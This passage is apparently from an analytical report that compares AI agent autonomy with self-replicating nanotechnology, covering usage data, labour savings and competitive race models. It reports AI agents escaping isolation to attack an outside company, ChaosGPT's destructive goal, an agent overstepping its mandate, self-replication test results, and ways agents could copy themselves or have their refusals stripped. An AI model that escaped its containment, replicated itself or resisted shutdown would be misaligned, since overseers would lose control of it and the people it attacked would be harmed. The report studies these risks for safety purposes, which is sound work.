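OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and plenty of expert help, so they aren't typical of ordinary offices, but they may show where other companies are heading. People also gave Codex longer jobs. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An AI classifier estimated these times from the requests, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

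Token counts probably overstate the agents' share of the value. An agent may write thousands of tokens while it searches files and fixes its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot can give a useful warning in one sentence. The products also overlap, since about 22% of exchanges in ChatGPT used an outside tool, such as a web search or a program, compared with about 60% in Codex.

However, token use has some connection to value. In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about better-paid work generally used more tokens. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

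### How long agents work alone

At the start of 2026, most agents still worked for short periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

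People can let Claude Code run longer and still supervise it. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching for problems.

Johnston and colleagues found that by June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours a day. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work a day, which required running several agents at once, so they could not have read everything the agents did.

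Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and when the work was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is close to the division of labour that premise 5 requires, and no rule imposed it.

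A rule that reserved irreversible actions for people might also affect few of agents' actions. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Claude, working from limited information, found signs of human involvement in 73% of them and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. But an action's share of the count may differ greatly from its share of the value. For example, sending the final contract is one action among hundreds, but it may be the only one the client pays for.

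If revenue were proportional to output tokens, OpenAI without Codex would keep about 37% of its revenue from organizations and 84% of its revenue from individuals. The real loss might be smaller, because many customers would return to the chatbot and many pay a fixed subscription. It might also be larger, because Codex was growing quickly and its users were unusually active. A strict tool-only policy might therefore keep anywhere from two-fifths to four-fifths of the revenue, too wide a range to settle premise 5. A policy that allowed bounded agents would probably keep nearly all of it, as long as customers could not buy something less restricted elsewhere.

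### Whole jobs

The case for agents is strongest when value is measured by labour saved. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name.

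A success rate of 41.3% can save a lot of labour even if a person checks everything. Suppose each project takes a professional 20 hours and checking the agent's version takes 2. If the agent tries 100 projects and the professional redoes the failures, checking takes 200 hours and redoing takes about 1,174. The total is about 1,374 hours instead of 2,000, a saving of 31%. At a success rate of 2.5%, the same arrangement would take 2,150 hours, 150 more than working without the agent.

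The index measures what agents can do alone, so it doesn't show how much of the saving requires an agent. A designer who used a chatbot for every step might also finish in much less than 20 hours. Each project is also a bounded task that ends when the client receives the files. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore evidence in favour of agents over strict tools, but not in favour of open-ended goals.

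A strict tool is less suited to very large programs. In 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to convert Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days, and no other engineer supervised the work. Reading that much code at 400 lines an hour would take more than 1,300 hours, or 33 working weeks. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. These projects would lose most of their speed if people had to approve every change, but bounded agents could still be checked by automated tests and a final review.

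*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compares two Perplexity products on ordinary office work. Search answers questions with cited sources, while Computer is an agent that can browse, write programs and produce finished documents. The paper examines 10,000 pairs of sessions, one in each product, that began with nearly identical requests. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. The paper estimates that the user would need 269 minutes to complete the task with Search and 36 minutes with Computer.

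To work out how much of the total saving Search provides, one also needs the time the task would take without AI. If that is T minutes, then

share kept by Search = (T − 269) / (T − 36)

The share exceeds half only if T is more than 502 minutes, so Search would have to save nearly four hours on a task that still took four and a half hours with its help. This result is discouraging for strict tools, but Search is not the best strict tool available. A chatbot that drafted the whole document would leave the user with less to do. The human times are also estimates, and the data come from the company that sells both products.

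People can sometimes get the same product from a tool as from an agent, but with more effort. Anthropic found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in its chat products, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so the agent mainly saved the writer from guiding each draft. Some writers might still prefer to guide the drafts because the article turns out better.

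### From code to finished software

The best evidence on labour comes from programmers, because they first used tools that suggested code and later used agents that wrote it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier.

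Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. Supervised agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. The table shows the increase after developers added each kind of tool to the earlier ones. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version ready for users.

| Tools in use | Increase in commits | Increase in releases |
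|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% | 10% |
| Autocomplete and supervised agents | 140% | 30% |
| All of these and autonomous agents | 180% | Not measured separately |

Autocomplete accounted for 40 of the 180 percentage points gained in commits (22%) and about a third of the measured gain in releases. Autocomplete and supervised agents together accounted for 78% of the gain in commits. By these figures, a strict tool-only policy fails the test for premise 5, but one that kept a developer closely involved would pass.

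The comparison is unfair to tools because Demirer and colleagues measured autocomplete among developers who adopted it in 2022, when models were much weaker, and agents in 2025 and later. Some of the agents' advantage must come from better models, which would also improve a tool. Developers might also adopt AI just before a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, and found no lasting rise in commits.

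The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review changes, combine them and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in several online stores, but no increase in the use of new applications in their first three months. Either many of the new ones weren't worth using or people hadn't found them yet. So an agent may write far more code than a tool but produce only slightly more software that people want.

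### A person, an AI system, or both

Autonomy would be worth less if people improved AI's results by staying involved. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

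Two of the experiments show why. In one, AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69% because they sometimes overruled it wrongly. In another, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. The people knew more about birds and were better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most used much simpler systems than today's. Where AI has since overtaken people, a rule that gives people the final choice may lower accuracy.

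Newer trials mostly compare a person who has AI with one who doesn't. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* lists several:

- In a trial with 453 professionals, ChatGPT reduced writing time by 40% and raised quality by 18%.
- Among 5,172 customer-support workers, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14%.
- In three trials with 4,867 software developers, GitHub Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%.
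- Experienced developers working on open-source projects took 19% longer when they used AI tools.

*Work Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, in which individuals with AI matched teams without it at developing new products. These trials show that AI can save substantial labour while a person does the job, though not always, as the result for experienced developers shows. None of the trials tested an agent working alone, so they can't show what one would have added.

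Later usage data suggest that a knowledgeable person still improves an agent's work. Anthropic rated how well users of Claude Code understood their task and looked for hard evidence of success, such as software passing its tests. It found such evidence in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions with users of intermediate or greater expertise. The comparison adjusted for the type and value of the task, but more expert users may have chosen easier problems or described success more clearly.

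Dividing work into bounded tasks can create extra work. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that handing part of a job to AI speeds up that part but can make it fit less well with the whole. Someone then has to review that part against the goal and make it fit. An agent responsible for the whole job might avoid some of this work, but it might also misunderstand the goal from the start.

Even large savings on individual tasks may not show up in a company's results. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) describes a survey of 9,000 workers, who said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. A few months later, Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026) reported on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, in which more than 80% of firms had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

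A strict tool-only policy would plausibly keep between a fifth and a half of the labour that AI saves. The lower figure comes from programming, and the upper one allows for better tools and for work that agents do less well. Supervised agents with bounded tasks might keep three-quarters or more. Both ranges rely heavily on a single industry in which software can test much of the output, and the second could fall as agents improve. At a success rate of 41.3%, a person who checks every freelance project catches a lot of bad work. At 99%, the same person would spend 200 hours checking a hundred projects to catch one failure, and clients would have to decide whether catching it justified the time.

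## How easily a tool can be turned into an agent

The nanotechnology analogy is weakest at premise 4, which requires developers to leave autonomy out of AI "in the same way". A client who decides that checking an agent's work is no longer worth the time can usually drop the check by changing a setting. A nanofactory owner who wanted a free-living replicator would have a much harder job, because somebody would first have to invent the machinery that the fabricators lack.

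### A hundred lines of code

The scaffold that turns a language model into an agent can be a very simple program. It sends the model a task and tells it which commands it may use. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes another command. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

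Hobbyists tried early to turn language models into agents. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a game developer published Auto-GPT, which had the model divide a goal into smaller tasks and work through them. It attracted enormous interest but mostly failed, often by repeating the same steps. Within weeks somebody had given a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for information about weapons and posted messages on Twitter, but it was harmless because it was incompetent. Freitas had suspected that somebody might build gray goo just for the challenge, and in AI the equivalent attempt took only a few sentences of instructions.

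Agents have since become far more competent while their scaffolds have become simpler. SWE-bench tests whether AI can fix real problems that programmers have reported in open-source software. In March 2024, a fairly elaborate scaffold called SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the benchmark's problems. In July 2025, the same project's mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of code, solved 65% of a smaller set that people had screened for quality. Anthropic had reported 70% for the model used in that test, with its own unpublished scaffold. According to *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, mini-SWE-agent later reached 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The 2024 and 2025 scores come from different sets of problems, so they don't measure progress exactly, but the improvement clearly didn't come from longer scaffolds.

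Most of the skill in today's agents came from the models. Early chatbots were good at little besides conversation, so the scaffold had to keep them on task. Developers then trained models to use tools and work through long jobs, which put much of that skill into the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, compared the best scaffolds with a minimal one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best ones raised the success rate on SWE-bench, a coding test, by almost 40%, but that the gap was closing by 2025. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy to show the difference.

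A company that sells a chatbot without a scaffold therefore leaves out much less than it would have in 2023. The scaffold is a short, free program, simple enough to teach in a tutorial. The company could make the chatbot harder to turn into an agent by also leaving out training in tool use. That would be closer to leaving out a metabolism, but it would make the model worse at work that many customers want.

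By 2026 people no longer had to write the scaffold themselves. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025, is a free personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. The user chooses which company's model it uses. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that a few text files give the model an identity, a memory and a set of abilities, and that the lab can start a new agent with a single command. One student told his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do, and later discovered that it had made him a dating profile and was screening possible matches. A vague instruction and wide access had produced something close to an agent with a broad mandate, though nobody had set out to build one.

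### Absent or locked up

A system that lacks a dangerous function may look exactly like one in which the function is present but locked. One way to tell them apart is to ask what a competent person with access to the whole system would need in order to convert it. The function is absent if that person would have to invent something, and only locked if a password, a file or a different setting would be enough.

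The table applies this test to four of the five capabilities gray goo would need. A nanofactory already has the fifth, fabrication, much as a capable AI system can already write programs and plan. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with them and a suitable computer can run the model.

| What a free-living replicator needs | In a nanofactory | AI counterpart | In a typical AI system |
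|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Absent: the machines have no means of travelling | Network access | Withheld: the computer has a connection, and the operator decides what the model can reach |
| A stored description of itself | Withheld: the factory's computer holds the file whenever it makes a duplicate | Access to its own weights | Withheld: the weights are on the computers that run the model, but it has no permission to copy them |
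| A metabolism to make feedstock | Absent: somebody would have to invent the chemistry | Computing power and money | Withheld: suitable computers already exist, and the operator controls the budget |
| A protective shell | Absent: only the factory as a whole has a casing | The ability to keep running when people try to remove it | Partly absent: models were still poor at this in 2025 |

The third row shows the largest difference. A nanofactory's fabricators are safe partly because nature contains nothing they can use. But the world is full of computers built to run whatever software they receive, and many can be rented. An AI system that got out of its laboratory would need money or stolen access to use them, but it wouldn't need a new way to turn natural materials into something usable, as a fabricator would.

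Developers are also offering agents more ways to handle money. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connections between AI systems and financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new connections increasingly let an agent carry out transactions, whereas earlier ones had mostly let it read and analyse data. The listings don't measure how much people used these connections, but they do show how easily an operator can give an AI system abilities it lacks.

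A goal without limits is even easier to supply, because it can be a sentence in the instructions. An operator can give a bounded system an open-ended task, without modifying the system, by writing "keep increasing the balance of this account" and never stopping the loop. The system may not be able to pursue that task competently for weeks.

Withholding a function also depends on restrictions that the AI system itself might defeat, and it may be skilled at finding ways around them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation and attacked an outside company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A fabricator could do nothing similar, however clever its control program. Withholding access does protect people as long as the restrictions hold, because the same models could not have attacked anyone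 if they had only returned text to a careful reader.

### Tests of self-copying

A scaffold is enough to turn a tool into an agent. To replicate without help, the agent would also have to obtain a copy of its model, find somewhere to run it and keep it running.

AISI tests these abilities separately. Its *RepliBench* (2025) contains 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover acquiring resources, copying model weights, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. The five leading models that AISI first tested posed no credible threat of replicating, but they succeeded at many of the steps and were improving quickly. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

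Those figures overstate what the models could have done outside the laboratory. The tasks were simplified, and the models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up a copy and keeping it running. In a real attempt, a model would also have to complete every stage in sequence without being noticed. If it had an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Repeated attempts would improve its odds but also create more opportunities to detect it. AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

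More recent tests of the whole sequence are less reassuring. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in Anthropic's simplified tests. Smaller models could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match this by the end of 2026, and replicators that run on cheap household devices might be possible soon afterwards.

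Such a replicator might take days to double, compared with 1,000 seconds for Drexler's assembler. At one doubling every two days, a single copy would still become about 33,000 in a month if nothing stopped it. More importantly, Drexler's replicators would have had to process the natural world, whereas these would use devices that people had already manufactured and connected. They could not consume the biosphere and would run out of suitable devices, but Zhou and Freeman expected them to be hard to shut down because they would have no central off switch.

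An agent can also copy itself without copying the model. *RepliBench* included this possibility, and *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) discusses it at length. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model might take up a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. Over a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, sending the weights would take more than nine days, while sending the agent's files would take 0.04 seconds. An agent that copied only its files would depend on some company's model.

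That dependence resembles the broadcast architecture, in which small constructors can do nothing once the signal stops. A model provider that recognized such an agent could refuse to answer it, and hosting companies and payment services could cut it off. But an agent can switch to a different model, while a constructor in Freitas and Merkle's design would have no second broadcaster. Removing something that has already spread can be difficult even with wide cooperation. Law enforcement agencies from eight countries acted together against the Emotet malware in 2021, and within a year it was spreading again.

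Copies of this kind could also evolve. The Foresight Guidelines recommended encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would leave it unusable. By contrast, an agent usually still works after someone adds, deletes or rewrites a sentence in its text files. Versions that spread better would become more common, whatever their original owners had wanted. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which are costly but don't threaten civilization. It considers a model that copies its own weights more dangerous, but says text-copying agents will probably arrive first.

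### Converting a predictor

Some ways of turning a language model into an agent would work less well on Bengio's Scientist AI. If its training worked as LawZero intends, it would have no preferences about events and so no reason to look for a way out of its computer. Taking the scaffold away from an ordinary chatbot, by contrast, would not remove any preferences the model already had.

A person who wanted an agent could still build one around the predictor. At each step, another model could suggest twenty possible actions, the predictor could estimate how likely each was to achieve the goal, and a short program could carry out the one with the highest estimate. A job of 100 steps would take 2,000 estimates. This would be slower than using a model trained to act, and the extra computing would cost money, but it would not be an engineering problem. An existing agent could also consult Scientist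 AI as a customer would and make better plans than its own model could produce.

One advantage of an agent built this way is that people could read its goal in the scaffold, and the predictor would not add a hidden one. That would help an operator who wanted a safe agent, but it would not restrain one who deliberately wrote a harmful goal.

LawZero defends against such use with a guardrail that blocks dangerous answers and a ban on questions about how agents would behave. Both work only while the developer runs the system. Somebody with the weights could delete the guardrail, or train the predictor further by trial and reward until it acted like any other agent. Bengio and colleagues' safety result applies to a predictor trained by their method, so it offers no assurance once the predictor has been retrained by a different method. Scientist AI is therefore much better protected against developing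 dangerous autonomy by itself than against people who want to add it.

### Open weights

Some developers publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download, run and modify them. This clearly benefits researchers and users who need to keep their data private. It also means the developer can no longer withhold anything in the table. Whoever downloads the model has its weights and decides whether to connect it to a network, how much computing power to give it and whether to stop it.

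AISI reports that users who have their own copy of a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals with basic techniques, and can disable any separate monitoring program. The developer also cannot repair a weakness discovered later, because it no longer controls the copies. People who built a nanofactory from a complete published design could remove every software restriction too, but they would still have to invent a metabolism for it and a way for it to move.

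Open models are also fairly close to the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that a joint British and American test found a larger gap in one demanding area, offensive hacking. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with the hacking.

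The lag gives closed developers' restraint some value. If they all kept their best models from acting alone, defenders would have some months to prepare before people could build agents of similar ability from open models. AISI calls such an interval an "adaptation buffer". Defenders could use it to repair software or strengthen defences, but a missing metabolism would give much longer protection, lasting until somebody solved a hard problem in chemistry. GLM-5.2, which can replicate in Anthropic's simplified tests, is an open model, so that ability is already available to anyone who can run it.

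Publishing a model's weights would be safer if developers could leave dangerous abilities out of the model. AISI describes early evidence that removing some harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, although it was unclear how precisely this works. The method suits specialized knowledge, such as how to make a particular weapon, because developers can identify many of the documents that teach it. But they have no similar set of documents to remove to keep a model from learning to pursue a goal over many steps. A model uses that ability to repair a program or organize a trip, and an operator can redirect it by changing the instructions.

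## Competitive pressure against restraint

An operator can give a bounded system an open-ended task by rewriting a few sentences of its instructions, so restraint depends heavily on whether anyone gains from the change. Premise 6 is that competition will not reward it. McCluskey compared nanotechnology with AI in 2019 and thought most nanotechnology developers would clearly prefer the nanofactory, because it was safer and had few drawbacks. He found the incentives for AI less clear, since it was hard to tell whether general agents would offer anything that services lacked. He also worried about who would get there first, because developers at a company like Google might be satisfied with services, but a poorly funded startup might be tempted to gamble on an agent.

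### What a developer gains and what it risks

McCluskey's contrast can be put as a condition. Let g be a developer's private gain from adding autonomy, including new sales, lower costs and customers who would otherwise go to a rival. Let h be the part of the expected harm that falls on the same developer. If no outside rule applies and the developer considers only its own interests, it leaves the autonomy out only when

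g < h

In nanotechnology, the claim is that autonomy would have been a disadvantage to the manufacturer. A free-living replicator would have been more complicated and less efficient, so a manufacturer would have left the autonomy out even if all the harm fell on other people.

For AI, g is positive in many kinds of work, so restraint depends on h, which can be far smaller than the total harm. Suppose extra autonomy adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. If autonomy would earn it $20 billion, it profits by going ahead, even though the world is $80 billion worse off. A startup worth $50 million would expect to lose at most $500,000, which supports McCluskey's worry about startups. Founders who fear for their own lives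 have a larger h than this calculation gives, but they may also believe that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway.

The size of g depends on what rivals do. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Two companies each earn 10 if both sell only restrained systems. A company that adds autonomy earns 1 from new business and takes 4 from its rival, unless the rival has added autonomy too. Each company that adds autonomy also creates an expected loss of 2 for itself and 2 for its rival.

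| | B restrains | B adds autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| **A adds autonomy** | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

Whatever B does, A earns 3 more by adding autonomy, because g is 5 and h is 2. The same is true for B. So both add it and earn 7 each, when they could have earned 10 each by leaving it out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies can end up in it without being reckless or mistaken.

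If courts made each company pay for the harm it did to outsiders, h might rise to 6, and a company would then lose 1 by adding autonomy, whatever its rival did. A rule binding both companies would also work, because neither could take customers from the other and both would prefer 10 to 7. If g were −1, as the nanotechnology argument implies for replicators, companies would leave autonomy out even without courts or rules.

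*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges this picture for countries, arguing that racing is not in their own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. The table leaves out this effect because each company treats the other's choice as fixed.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard formal model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

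A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

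es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The left side of the first equation is g for a small cut in safety, and the right side is h. Each extra team makes h smaller, because a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins.

When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Four teams choose s = 0.25, which raises the chance to 75%. If two teams have an enmity (e) of only 0.5, both take full safety precautions.

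Knowing how capable the teams are makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leading team that sees a rival close behind.

This model applies to leaving out autonomy if doing so slows a team down, as it might if people had to approve each step of an AI company's research. But two of the model's assumptions may make restraint look harder than it is. It assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its most hated rival, and that each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do.

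### When disaster costs more than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the first of those assumptions. In its model, two states choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can harm a state more than victory would benefit it.

If both states think a catastrophe would be harmful enough, they pause. If they think the harm would be small enough, they race, especially when they are almost level. In between, each state would pause if it could trust the other to pause, but would race if the other raced. The companies in the table would face the same problem if h were 6 while the rival held back but only 3 once the rival had added autonomy. The lower value would reflect that a disaster was already fairly likely. A company would then lose 1 by adding autonomy first but gain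 2 by following. In other cases, the leading state pauses from a position of strength while the weaker state races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. That is encouraging only if governments share the fear and act on it. In October 2026, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the American president had refused to cooperate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which governments see coming second as infinitely bad and so no finite h can exceed g.

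### Firms that watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can keep adjusting how fast they develop their technology. Safety research advances steadily on its own. When the more advanced company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the only stable outcome in the main analysis is that both race. If it is high, racing is not stable, and the leader stops at some point to wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. For risks in between, racing and waiting are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

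This is more hopeful than the 2013 model and needs no regulator or goodwill, but it does require each company to see what the other is doing. The longer a company can develop a system internally before rivals notice, the larger the lead it can build before they respond, and the more attractive it becomes to abandon restraint. Information therefore helps here, whereas it was harmful in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams could not respond to it. Rivals can see at once when a company releases an autonomous agent to the public, but it is much harder for them to see how much freedom the company gives the agents that do its own research.

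*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to separate g from h. It models three companies competing for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives first. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three have at stake, so each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers instead bear the risk themselves.

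In Gan's scenario, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that is better than human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the single pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Requiring each to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, would reduce the chance only to 53.6%.

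Removing the contest for the prize before the problem of shared danger closes more than 90% of the gap between the two chances of catastrophe. Averaged over both orders of removal, it closes 65%. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, these figures are 69% and 44%. So making companies pay for more of the harm would help, but reducing what they win by being first may matter as much or more.

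The result depends partly on Gan's choice to set the strength of competition so that companies would race at the speed he had assumed. The model therefore estimates how strong competition would have to be to explain that speed, and does not measure competition between real companies. The more robust finding is that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

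Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their findings at once, since none could get ahead. Publishing everything, including model weights, would remove much of a company's reason to race, but it would also let anyone add the autonomy that the companies had left out.

People do not always calculate this way. In a laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices reflected what the opponent did, how they had started and a fear of falling behind. Their general attitude to risk did not explain the behaviour by itself. This suggests that a company might loosen its restrictions after a rival's launch even if a careful estimate of g and h favoured keeping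 them.

### Fast decisions and important ones

Drexler responds by distinguishing tactical decisions, which he expects people to hand over, from strategic ones, which he expects them to keep. He counts high-frequency trading as tactical. At higher levels, he argues, decisions take longer, mistakes do more harm and people disagree about what they want, so handing decisions over brings more risk and less benefit. In terms of the condition, h is higher and g is lower for deciding whether to go to war than for steering a missile.

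People can take a long time to decide on a strategy that still allows a fast response. Drexler points out that American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. People can also approve a strategy that allows great flexibility in an emergency. He expects leaders to keep their authority unless somebody more powerful removes them.

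Trading firms largely divide the work as he describes. People decide what to trade and how much to risk, and programs place the orders. The American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows what can go wrong. According to the regulators' report, a large investor used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program's only instruction was to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-speed traders then began rapidly passing the contracts to one another, which increased trading volume, so the program sold faster. Share indexes fell by another 5–6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly after an automatic five-second pause in the futures market.

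No program had made a strategic decision, but many small decisions by many firms had moved the whole market before anybody could deliberate. The case therefore supports Drexler's view of what people delegate, but counts against his view that keeping the strategic decisions is enough. The remedy was also a common rule. Regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares, and no firm loses its advantage by pausing because every firm has to stop.

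Trading also shows how much it matters who bears the harm. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software, and outside investors had to rescue it. That gave other firms an obvious reason to test their own software. In the flash crash, by contrast, the losses fell on many people who had no connection with the selling program.

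During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Armies kept using automatic air defence, as Drexler would expect, because a crew that deliberates too long may be killed by a real missile.

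At the highest level of command, governments have so far left the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Keeping people in control fits Drexler's prediction well, but no government has yet had an AI adviser with a long record of better judgement than its generals.

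Drexler's argument is weakest on rapid escalation. If two automated defences began firing at each other, they might start a war within seconds. Leaders could still decide what to do next, but they would not have chosen to start the war. Drexler thinks surprises that require a large strategic response at superhuman speed will be rare. He may be right, but such rare events could account for most of the danger.

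### Assistants that keep working

In 2026, companies began selling agents to ordinary people, who use them to avoid spending time and attention on their affairs. Speed explains little of this use, since tasks like rearranging a family calendar don't need to be done in milliseconds. Drexler's division between tactical and strategic decisions doesn't really address the wish to save time and attention.

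Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA. OpenAI launched its rival product, Dots, on 29 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* describes agents that stay on and each have their own cloud computer. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the same day's products were meant to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life.

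At first OpenAI offered Dots only to its Pro subscribers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the agents needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people used them. Just over two months later, on 2 December, OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month plan at no extra charge. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presented the move as part of the company's contest with Meta.

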